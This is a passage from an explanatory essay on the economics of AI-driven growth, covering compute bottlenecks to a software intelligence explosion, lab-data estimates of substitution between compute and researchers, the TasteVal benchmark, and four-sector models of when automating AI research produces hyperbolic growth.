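Forethought still expects labour's share to fall in the long run. One reason is that human services take up customers' time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi may not want a ride with a human driver even if it is free. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and other scarce things would also compete with human services for people's money.

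The main reason is that the example holds the list of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would stop wanting more horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, inventors created goods that no number of horses could replace. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in the sector less than 0.6 percent. AI that can invent new products could continue this pattern, although past inventions also needed human workers to produce them, which helped keep labour's share of income high.

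## Compute as an input to research

Research uses compute to run both AI researchers, which read, plan, write code and interpret results, and the experiments they design. In AI development, experiments are the larger use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

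Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but not necessarily more experiments. Much of the disagreement about AI-driven research stems from whether a model treats running researchers and running experiments as a single use of compute.

### Science done by compute

Restrepo extends his model of production to science and treats all scientific work alike. A technology level Z now multiplies output, and it improves according to

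growth rate of Z = (scientific work) / Z^β

This is Jones's equation for ideas with λ equal to 1. Restrepo assumes that all scientific work is a bottleneck, so compute eventually does part of every scientific task, as it does in production. Total scientific work then grows in proportion to compute instead of population.

If compute grows at rate g and a constant fraction of it goes to science, technology eventually grows at g/β and output at

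g × (1 + 1/β)

With β = 3.1, close to the value of about 3 that fits US data, the logarithm of output grows 1.32 times as fast as the logarithm of compute. If compute grew 53 percent a year, technology would improve 15 percent a year and output would grow 75 percent, compared with 53 percent if compute were used only for production. If compute grew 36 percent a year, output would grow 50 percent.

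These rates count as explosive, but growth stays exponential. If technology grew faster than g/β for a while, the difficulty of finding new ideas, Z^β, would rise faster than the compute used to find them, and progress would slow until the two grew at the same rate. Better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, but in this model it does not make the stock of compute grow faster, so research raises the growth rate once and the rate then stays constant. Restrepo concludes that a growth explosion would require an explosion in compute.

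The fraction of compute that goes to science affects the level of technology but not its long-run growth. With β at 3.1, doubling that fraction eventually raises technology by 25 percent. Restrepo derives that about 24 percent of compute should go to science if compute grows 53 percent a year, people discount the future by 2 percent a year, and their well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption. An economy that starts behind its scientific frontier should devote more than that at first.

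### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

Software can improve even when nobody buys more chips. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research, their discoveries let the same chips run more AI researchers, and progress keeps speeding up. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study when this is possible. They combine research compute K, which runs experiments, and cognitive labour L, which comes from people or AI, into a single measure of research effort:

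F = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Software efficiency S then improves according to

growth rate of S = θ × F^λ / S^β

Once AI can replace human researchers, L rises with S, because each improvement lets the chips run more AI researchers. K stays the same.

If σ is below 1, research compute limits research effort. However much labor L grows, research effort F can only approach K × (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)). Ideas still get harder to find, so S^β keeps rising after F levels off, and software progress slows down again. It could accelerate forever only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

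Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling for several values of σ, with equal weights on compute and labour. The table adds the effect of large but finite increases in labour. Research effort starts at 1.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times more labour | Effort with a million times more labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
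| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

The debate is therefore about fairly small differences in σ. With σ at 0.5, a million times more researchers would only double research effort, while at 0.91 they would raise it a hundredfold, and the ceiling would hardly matter in the early stages.

Forethought quotes Epoch AI's argument for a low ceiling. Epoch takes σ = 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's work on US manufacturing and concludes that a software-only acceleration would end before software became ten times more efficient. Forethought could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but the equations give a similar one. At σ = 0.7, effort can rise to at most about five times its starting level. If returns to research (λ/β) are one, software progress is back at its original pace by the time efficiency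 has risen fivefold.

### Evidence from four AI labs

Evidence from factories may not apply to AI labs, so Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the labs' own choices. Their data contain 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. If a lab minimizes its costs, its ratio of research compute to staff should rise by σ percent when compute becomes one percent cheaper relative to wages. They estimate σ as the slope of this relationship.

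This first method gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and researchers easy substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the labs still spent a growing share of their research budgets on it.

The second method counts experiments instead of FLOP. As models grow, researchers may have to test ideas on larger models, so Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by training compute to get the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its leading models. This method gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimate is much lower than the first method's because training runs grew faster than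 compute got cheaper. Each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet labs spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments, as firms do when the price rises for an input they cannot replace.

The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Labs do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, although the two sources may define research and training differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would bias the results only if the true ratio changed over time.

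The assumption especially weakens the second method because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. The data on compute per employee then contain no independent information about experiments, and the estimate depends on how staff numbers moved with prices and the size of training runs. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

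### How distant the limit may be

In his analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson accepts that compute could limit software progress but expects this to matter only after a large acceleration. He distrusts estimates from manufacturing partly because the ratio of labour to capital in such studies varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be higher than short-run ones, since firms find new production methods that suit the inputs they have. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

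Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. A survey that Davidson cites asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times faster. The sample is small, but this guess exceeds the fivefold maximum that σ = 0.7 implies for an unlimited number of ordinary researchers.

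Davidson also argues that better software can reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments with such models. Research compute then rises with S, just as cognitive labour does. If both rise in proportion to S, research effort does too, whatever the value of σ. Progress then accelerates if returns to research are above one.

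This argument fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful, because leading models grow along with software efficiency. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years without any visible slowdown in software progress. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero for these experiments, but it does not show how well labs could do without any growth in compute, since their research budgets and training runs both grew throughout the period.

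Davidson, the main defender of a distant limit, concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1. He bases this range mainly on which maximum speed-ups seem plausible. After talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited cognitive labour, he finds a maximum below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

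Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that models that treat cognitive labour as the only research input overstate the case for an explosion if experiments also matter and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need.

### Constant compute without a fixed σ

A more general model avoids choosing σ. Keep the stock of chips constant, and suppose that a one percent improvement in software raises research effort by δ percent through all channels together. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λδ − β), so progress accelerates if

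δ × (λ/β) > 1

The earlier positions are special cases of this model. If software makes AI researchers and experiments cheaper in equal proportion, δ is 1. If experiments get no cheaper, the result depends on σ. When σ is 1, δ equals labour's weight in research, 1 − a, and when σ is below 1, δ falls towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows. In this model, a static estimate of σ cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on how much each discovery adds to the next round of research.

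Ho and Whitfill (2025) work through the middle case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimate that each year between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field rose threefold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, these figures imply returns to research of about 0.96. With constant compute, only labour's third of the effort can grow, so the product in the condition above is about 0.32, far below the threshold.

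Faster software progress would change this result. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, Epoch AI's current best guess, the same calculation would give returns of 2.0 and a product of 0.67. Efficiency would have to rise about thirtyfold a year to reach the threshold, a rate still within Epoch's range. Ho and Whitfill also point out that they count only OpenAI's inputs, although OpenAI builds on academic work. Academic research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated returns.

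Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop from data on how useful AI is. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that software progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raises AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived. The loop is therefore still too weak to sustain acceleration, but the gain per point has been growing.

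An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If current kernels reach 50 percent of a chip's potential, AI can at most double their efficiency, however good it becomes at writing them. Progress would speed up until AI had used up such gains, and would then depend on solving harder problems, such as finding new model designs.

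### Software gains that depend on scale

All these calculations assume that researchers can improve software efficiency independently of the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this assumption by removing individual innovations from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then need. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations whose benefits do not depend on scale explain less than a tenfold gain.

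Most of the rest appears to come from two changes that help large models more than small ones. Extrapolated to 2023 training runs, the move from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute required by a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these changes make up 88 percent of the gains that the paper can account for, measured in logarithms. The full reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360 times at about 10²² FLOP, but only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Over eleven years, efficiency therefore doubles every year at the larger scale and rises 31 percent a year at the smaller one.

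If compute stopped growing, labs would keep the gains they had already made, but existing innovations would stop becoming more valuable each year. New ones would also be harder to find, because an algorithm that is transformative at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Some might even perform worse there. These possibilities are a problem for Davidson's suggestion that AI researchers could rely on ever smaller experiments.

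The exact multipliers are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 depends on extending the experimental trend across several powers of ten. The study does not cover later training methods, including those behind reasoning models. Its evidence best supports the general point that past rates of software progress, measured while compute was growing quickly, are likely to overstate the progress possible with a fixed stock of chips.

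### Better experiments from the same chips

A researcher with good judgment needs fewer experiments. If AI systems gain better judgment as well as becoming more numerous, the same chips can produce more knowledge, which raises δ. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this judgment directly. It tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a small language model. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. A run could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. A model that reaches the experts' best score with half the compute has a compute multiplier of 2.

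Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months throughout. The recent models have mainly become faster at reaching good results, so the three-month trend may not carry over to problems where it is hard to find any solution.

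Part of the study bears on whether inference can substitute for experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn let one model, Claude Opus 5.0, spend different amounts of inference on planning and analysis, and its multiplier rose as it used more. At the highest setting it also had to keep working while experiments ran, and it began to predict results in advance and to decide when it would stop an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute as at its normal maximum setting, at 53 percent higher total cost. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the highest setting may have brought no further gain, but the overall pattern suggests that inference can replace some experiments.

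The tasks were easier to judge than much frontier research because participants could quickly score each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts did not invent any either, so this result reflects the limits of 40-hour projects more than a difference between people and AI.

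TasteVal also gives participants a problem, whereas researchers have to decide what is worth studying. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests part of this skill by asking which of two AI safety proposals is better. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only an estimated 77 percent of the time, so this kind of judgment is hard to measure. If AI improves more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, TasteVal's trend overstates how fast AI's overall research judgment is improving.

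Jaffe and Sherburn add their trend to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which leaves out improvements in experimental judgment. If AI directs all experiments and no money goes to human researchers, software progress becomes self-sustaining for most of the plausible range of returns to researcher quality. If a third of spending still goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because they depend on a trend measured on one H100 also holding for the far larger experiments at leading labs.

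### Limits on dividing the work

Human researchers can become the bottleneck if AI can do only some research tasks. For this case, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 model by the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose equation for ideas appears above). If inference compute grows much faster than the number of human researchers, each additional unit of compute adds less to progress than the one before.

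Applying the weak-link formula for output to research shows the rough size of this effect. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up 80 percent of research, while people's work on the other 20 percent stays the same, research effort rises fivefold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and about 43-fold when σ is 0.7. More chips cannot raise it beyond these limits. Under this kind of bottleneck, an AI system that takes over another human task can do more for research than one that gets faster at tasks it already does.

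Full automation would remove the human bottleneck, but research might still be hard to divide. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard models let progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would, whereas two factories doing the same thing can make twice as many goods. Trammell therefore limits effective research effort to whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Software that lets teams of AI agents cooperate is one example.

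Some of the limit arises because some research has to be done in sequence. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each lasting a month and building on the one before. More chips allow more experiments in every round, but the project still takes ten months unless the chips become faster or the researchers need fewer rounds. Restrepo's model has no such limit, because doubling the compute that does science always doubles the pace of progress at a given level of technology.

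Better judgment can help where adding researchers cannot. TasteVal measures compute on a single chip that runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time. It does not mean that a lab could reach that result in the same time with half as many chips.

Coordination is the other difficulty. AI researchers can share code, notes and experimental results immediately, and new copies need no training, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

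Whether AI research accelerates depends partly on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

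Researchers have hardly begun to measure how many AI agents can work on the same problem before additional agents duplicate the others' work. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and recording the group size at which duplication begins. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point moves.

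## When output pays for more compute

A lab with a fixed stock of chips can make gains only through software. An economy can also buy more chips, and it can afford more of them when output rises. If the new chips raise output again, output and compute drive each other's growth. This feedback may fade, settle into steady growth or accelerate, depending on how much a one percent gain in output raises output again through the compute it pays for.

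### Machines in production and research

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of acceleration. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in double-exponential growth. A Type II explosion is hyperbolic growth.

Full automation of production gives Type I. Output is then A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, so growth speeds up as technology improves. Suppose a machine produces half its own value each year and the economy reinvests a fifth of output. The stock of machines then grows 10 percent a year before depreciation. If better technology doubles A, that rate rises to 20 percent.

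If machines do all the research and people do the production, Type II growth occurs only if returns to research are above one, a threshold about three times the estimate for the whole economy.

Hyperbolic growth can also come from partial automation of both. Let α be the elasticity of output to capital, as before, and let m be the fraction of research tasks that machines do. If tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, growth is hyperbolic when

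m × (λ/β) / (1 − α) > 1

A one percent improvement in technology raises output by one percent at first, and by 1/(1 − α) percent once capital has caught up. The extra capital raises research effort by m/(1 − α) percent, and this raises technology by λ/β times the percentage rise in effort. If this further rise in technology is more than one percent, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

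Trammell found an error in the original proof of this result. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) published a cleaner proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had written for him. Jones calls the left-hand side the "loop gain". Depreciation does not change the threshold, because it removes a constant percentage of capital each year while the growth rate produced by the loop keeps rising.

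Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reach the same condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* for an economy in which machines do all the research. They use returns to research of 0.32, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), so growth is hyperbolic if α is above 0.68. If machines did all the work, doubling them should roughly double output, which would put α near 1. But the condition holds even if doubling them raises output by only 60 percent.

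At a capital share of 0.4, close to today's, the loop gain with fully automated research is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. Automating research would therefore not be enough without a good deal of automation in production. If machines did only half of the research tasks, α would have to exceed 0.84.

### The cost of an AI worker

Growth could be explosive even without better technology, because an economy can build AI workers much faster than it can raise people. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a production function in which labour has an exponent of 0.7 and AI workers count as labour. With US figures for capital and the workforce, output grows more than 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

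$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate the cost at $15,000, the price of hardware that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, their figure for the human brain. Saving 20 percent of output is then enough. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers reduce the growth rate only slightly.

Growth in this model depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. Doubling that cost divides growth by 1.6, while growth is proportional to the saving rate, s. An H100 chip at $30,000 has about the same computing capacity as the estimate for the human brain, so at that price saving 20 percent gives growth of about 18 percent a year. If replacing a person took a hundred times more compute than that estimate, growth would be near 1 percent until hardware became cheaper. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* adds that the cost of robots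 is unclear and that a surge in demand could push up hardware prices, although better technology would probably lower them.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Both calculations describe an economy in which AI and robots can already do nearly everything, so they don't estimate how strong the feedback is when AI can do only a small part of the work.

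### A model with four sectors

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this earlier stage with one sector for ordinary production and three for research, which improve software, hardware and general technology. By "explosive" they mean hyperbolic growth.

In each sector, people and AI together supply

effective labour = L^(1−f) × C^f

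where L is the number of people in the sector, C is the effective compute working there and f is the fraction of the sector's labour tasks that AI does. Output depends on general technology A, ordinary capital K and effective labour:

Y = A × K^α × (effective labour in production)^(1−α)

Each of the three technologies follows Jones's equation for ideas, with its own λ and β. For software efficiency, leaving out a constant,

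growth rate of S = (effective labour in software research)^λ / S^β

Hardware efficiency H and general technology A follow the same rule. Compute is a second kind of capital, which firms buy with output:

yearly change in Q = a × H × Y − δ × Q

Q is the stock of compute, a is the share of output spent on it, and δ is the depreciation rate. Effective compute is again Q × S.

Growth is hyperbolic if

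fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA/(1 − α) > 1

The letters Y, S, H and A after f stand for production, software research, hardware research and general research. Each r is the returns to research (λ/β) for the corresponding technology, and 1 − α is labour's share of output.

The left-hand side adds up the further percentage increase in effective compute that results from one percent more of it. In production, the extra compute raises effective labour by fY percent. Output rises by (1 − α) × fY percent at first, and by the full fY percent once ordinary capital has grown to match. The economy then buys fY percent more compute. In software research, the extra compute raises effort by fS percent and software efficiency by fS × rS percent. Hardware research works in the same way, except that the better chips must first replace the old ones. General research raises A by fA × rA percent, and dividing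 by 1 − α accounts for the extra capital that follows.

### Hardware research on its own

The threshold is easiest to derive when AI works only in hardware research. Suppose output, software and the number of human researchers stay constant, and that firms replace their chips quickly. The stock of compute is then proportional to H, and AI's contribution to research effort is proportional to H^f. Putting this into the research equation gives

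growth rate of H = constant × H^(λf − β)

If λf is below β, the exponent is negative and progress slows as hardware improves, but if λf is above β, progress speeds up. The threshold is f × (λ/β) = 1, which is the general condition with every term except fH × rH set to zero.

If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, the returns are 5, and AI has to do 20 percent of the tasks for progress to continue at a constant rate. If AI does 10 percent, a tenfold improvement in hardware slows later progress by about a fifth. If it does 30 percent, the exponent is 0.1, and the same improvement makes later progress 26 percent faster.

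If the exponent is positive, the equation implies that H becomes infinite after 1/(exponent × starting growth rate) years. Hardware efficiency now grows 49 percent a year, a continuous rate of 0.40. At that starting rate, an exponent of 0.1 gives 25 years and an exponent of 0.01 gives 250. An economy just above the threshold can therefore grow for a very long time before the acceleration is noticeable.

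### How much automation the loop needs

Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology, and a labour share of 0.6. The condition becomes

fY + fS + 5 × fH + 0.53 × fA > 1

The table shows the fraction of tasks that AI must do if it does the same fraction in every sector listed and none elsewhere.

| Sectors where AI works | Fraction of tasks needed |
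|---|---|
| Software research | 100 percent |
| Production and software research | 50 percent |
| Hardware research | 20 percent |
| Software and hardware research | 17 percent |
| Production and hardware research | 17 percent |
| Production, software and hardware research | 14 percent |
| All four sectors | 13 percent |

Hardware research has the largest effect. One task in hardware research counts as much as five tasks in production and more than nine in general research. The four economists say in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that a hardware research task counts about ten times as much as a production task, but their condition gives five.

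Spending output on compute has only a modest effect on the share of tasks AI needs to do. When AI works only in software and hardware research, it needs to do 17 percent of the tasks. Adding production and general research, the two sectors whose gains pass through output, lowers this threshold only to 13 percent. If a fixed input such as land receives 10 percent of income, the threshold rises to just 14 percent, because the fixed input weakens only the links that run through output.

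Below the threshold, growth stays exponential and still depends on population growth. The effect of more automation is very uneven, however. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, the equations multiply long-run output growth by

(1 − f) / (1 − 7.53 × f)

where 7.53 is the sum of the four coefficients. Automating 5 percent of tasks raises long-run growth by half. Automating 10 percent multiplies it by 3.6, and automating 12 percent by about 9. Davidson and colleagues put the point at which growth doubles at 8 percent, while the rounded values used here give 7. An economy could therefore automate half the necessary tasks and show little sign of what the other half would do.

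### Given growth and growth that responds

Restrepo's economy has no such threshold, because he takes the growth of compute as given. The four-sector model gives the same kind of result if effective compute grows at a fixed rate. At 53 percent a year, AI adds about 10 percentage points to annual output growth if it does 15 percent of tasks in production and general research, and about 14 points if it does 20 percent. The growth rate is constant in both cases, and the added growth, measured in logarithms, rises in proportion to automation. If firms can spend part of the extra output on compute, and compute improves hardware and software, automating 15 percent of tasks in all four sectors is enough to keep the growth rate rising.

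Two economists can agree on what compute does and still disagree about long-run growth if they make different assumptions about whether extra output pays for more compute. A fixed growth rate for compute is reasonable if compute depends mainly on outside limits such as new factories or power plants. If AI can help build those too, a fixed rate leaves out the feedback from output to compute. The recent growth of compute is weak evidence about which assumption is better, because it came mostly from a rising share of spending going to compute and from hardware progress still made largely by people.

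### Returns to research by sector

The low threshold rests mostly on the figure of 5 for hardware, which comes from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues find that a doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is usually taken as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. But an 18-fold rise over about 45 years is only 6.6 percent a year, while transistor density that doubles every two years grows 41 percent a year. In logarithmic terms, the technology grew more than five times as fast as the research effort.

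Trammell and Korinek point out that this ratio measures returns only if chip research gained nothing from progress in other industries. If advances in optics, chemistry or software contributed, the true returns are lower. Past returns also may not continue if hardware approaches a physical limit, as it does in GATE. The next table varies only the returns to hardware research.

| Returns to hardware research | Threshold if AI does the same fraction of tasks everywhere |
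|---|---|
| 5 | 13 percent |
| 2.5 | 20 percent |
| 1 | 28 percent |
| 0 (no further progress) | 39 percent |

Even with no further hardware progress, the condition can be met without full automation. The loop through output matters much more in that case, because production and general research account for 61 percent of the remaining feedback. If hardware approached its limit after growth had begun to accelerate, an economy with 20 percent automation would fall back below the threshold.

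GATE's returns are lower mainly because they are measured against spending, which raises research effort only weakly. Measured against research effort, they would be 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software, almost the same as in the four-sector model. If AI labour raised research effort as weakly as spending does in GATE, the threshold for uniform automation would rise from 13 to 27 percent.

The software figure is uncertain because Davidson and colleagues draw on estimates from 0.83 to 1.3, which come from areas such as chess programs and computer vision rather than leading language models. At 0.83, even fully automating software research would not produce hyperbolic growth on its own. AI would need to do 77 percent of the research tasks to produce it if the figure were 1.3. The condition also leaves out the compute that experiments need and the limits on parallel research, both of which would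 weaken the research terms.

General research could have higher returns with AI than with people. As more people become researchers, their average ability may fall, which would make ideas look harder to find than they are. AI developers can avoid this decline by copying their best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of 0.6 for the returns to research after correcting for the decline. But returns of 0.6 would lower the uniform threshold only from 13.3 to 12.5 percent, because the term for general research is already small.

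AI researchers may also run short of information from the real economy, such as records of what people learn at work. In that case, Trammell and Korinek suggest, progress would eventually depend more on growth in output than on growth in effective compute. The loop would then have to run through production, its slower part.

### The simulated dates

The threshold doesn't determine timing, so Davidson and colleagues also simulate the model from a starting path based on recent AI progress. The dates below are when output becomes infinite in the model. The loop gain is the left-hand side of their condition.

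| Tasks that AI does | Loop gain | Years to infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20 percent in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| All software research, 5 percent elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 |

The last case is the fastest, although its loop gain is lower than that of the case with 20 percent everywhere. This is probably because software is already improving very quickly and each improvement works immediately on every installed chip. Better hardware takes effect only as new chips are bought, and general technology improves slowly. The loop gain shows whether growth will accelerate, but the date depends on how fast each part of the loop is growing at the start.

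The 5 percent automation in the other sectors is essential. With returns of 1, fully automating software research alone only just reaches the threshold, and software would improve at a constant rate. Automation in the other sectors contributes the remaining 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research.

All three dates depend on a starting path with investment rates of 41 and 25 percent of output. The lower rate is about what the world now invests in capital of every kind, and AI compute receives almost 1 percent. An economy would have to give up a great deal of consumption to begin on this path, before AI had made it much richer.

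Investment could rise as AI makes it more profitable. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving would not fall quickly enough to stop an acceleration that had already begun. Their result applies to an economy in which machines can replace workers throughout production, so it gives no reason to expect today's investors to multiply their spending before that point.

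An appendix to the paper uses slower starting growth. This has a large effect because, apart from population growth and depreciation, the pace of everything in the model depends on the starting growth rates. Halving all of those rates doubles the length of each stage, so six years would become about 12, and 16 years would become about 32.

The model also lets firms buy compute at a price that depends only on hardware efficiency. Near the end of the simulation, the stock of compute would have to multiply within months. Adjustment costs like those in GATE would make this extremely expensive and would cause the most delay in the final years, so the model's dates are better read as marking when growth runs into physical limits.

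One simplification works in the other direction. These simulations hold constant the fractions of tasks that AI does and use compute only to run AI systems. With more compute, developers could also train more capable systems that do more tasks. An economy that started at 10 percent automation, below the threshold, might then cross it a few years later.

Firms also need a reason to do the research. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which each invention replaces the last and people must complete every invention that machines begin. As machines speed up their part, inventors have less time to profit before someone replaces their product. In the limit, that time shrinks to zero, people stop doing research, and growth tapers off. Private firms may therefore not pay for the feedback loop even if it is technically strong enough. Public funding or longer protection for inventions could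 weaken this effect.

### How fast automation must advance

The most important assumption behind the 13 percent is that σ between tasks equals 1. Suppose AI does 13 percent of the labour tasks in a sector and AI labour grows a millionfold. With σ at 1, the sector's effective labour rises sixfold and would keep rising with more AI labour. With σ at 0.5, it can never rise more than 15 percent, because the other 87 percent of tasks still need people.

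Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks would shrink the terms in their condition as AI labour becomes abundant, but they show that growth can still be hyperbolic if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this.

An equation from Aghion and colleagues gives the speed needed to keep AI's share of a sector's labour costs constant, and with it the strength of the loop:

growth rate of (automated tasks / human tasks) = (1 − σ) × growth rate of (AI labour / human labour)

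The loop weakens if automation is slower than this and strengthens if it is faster. For a sector in which AI starts with 13 percent of both tasks and costs, the table shows the automated share needed to keep the loop equally strong as AI labour grows relative to human labour.

| Growth of AI labour relative to human labour | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 percent | 13 percent | 13 percent |
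| 100-fold | 79 percent | 60 percent | 37 percent |
| 10,000-fold | 99 percent | 94 percent | 70 percent |
| Millionfold | 99.96 percent | 99.3 percent | 90 percent |

With bottlenecks, the 13 percent threshold is therefore only a starting point. On a hyperbolic path, AI labour becomes infinite at a finite date, and the automated share must approach 100 percent by that date. The low threshold is compatible with the claim that nearly all work must eventually be automated, because the threshold applies at the start of the path and the claim applies near its end.

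Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a constant rate. That fraction has to keep rising to sustain hyperbolic growth.

The historical pace of automation is far too slow. If AI labour grew 53 percent a year relative to human labour and σ were 0.5, machines would have to take over 3 percent of the remaining tasks in the first year and eventually 19 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the pace over the past century was 1.7 percent a year. Effective compute has recently grown much faster than 53 percent a year, which would raise the required pace further.

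Whether AI can meet this pace depends on the rule that links compute to tasks. Under GATE's rule, if AI labour grew in proportion to training compute, a sector with 13 percent of its tasks automated would reach 43 percent after a 100-fold increase in compute, 73 percent after a 10,000-fold increase and 100 percent before a millionfold increase. This is fast enough at σ = 0.7. At σ = 0.5 it is too slow for most of that rise, so the loop would weaken, then recover as the last tasks were automated. If the ranking of tasks had no upper end, each tenfold increase in compute would have to automate 68 percent of the remaining tasks at σ = 0.5. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, a tenfold increase automates less than 1 percent of them.

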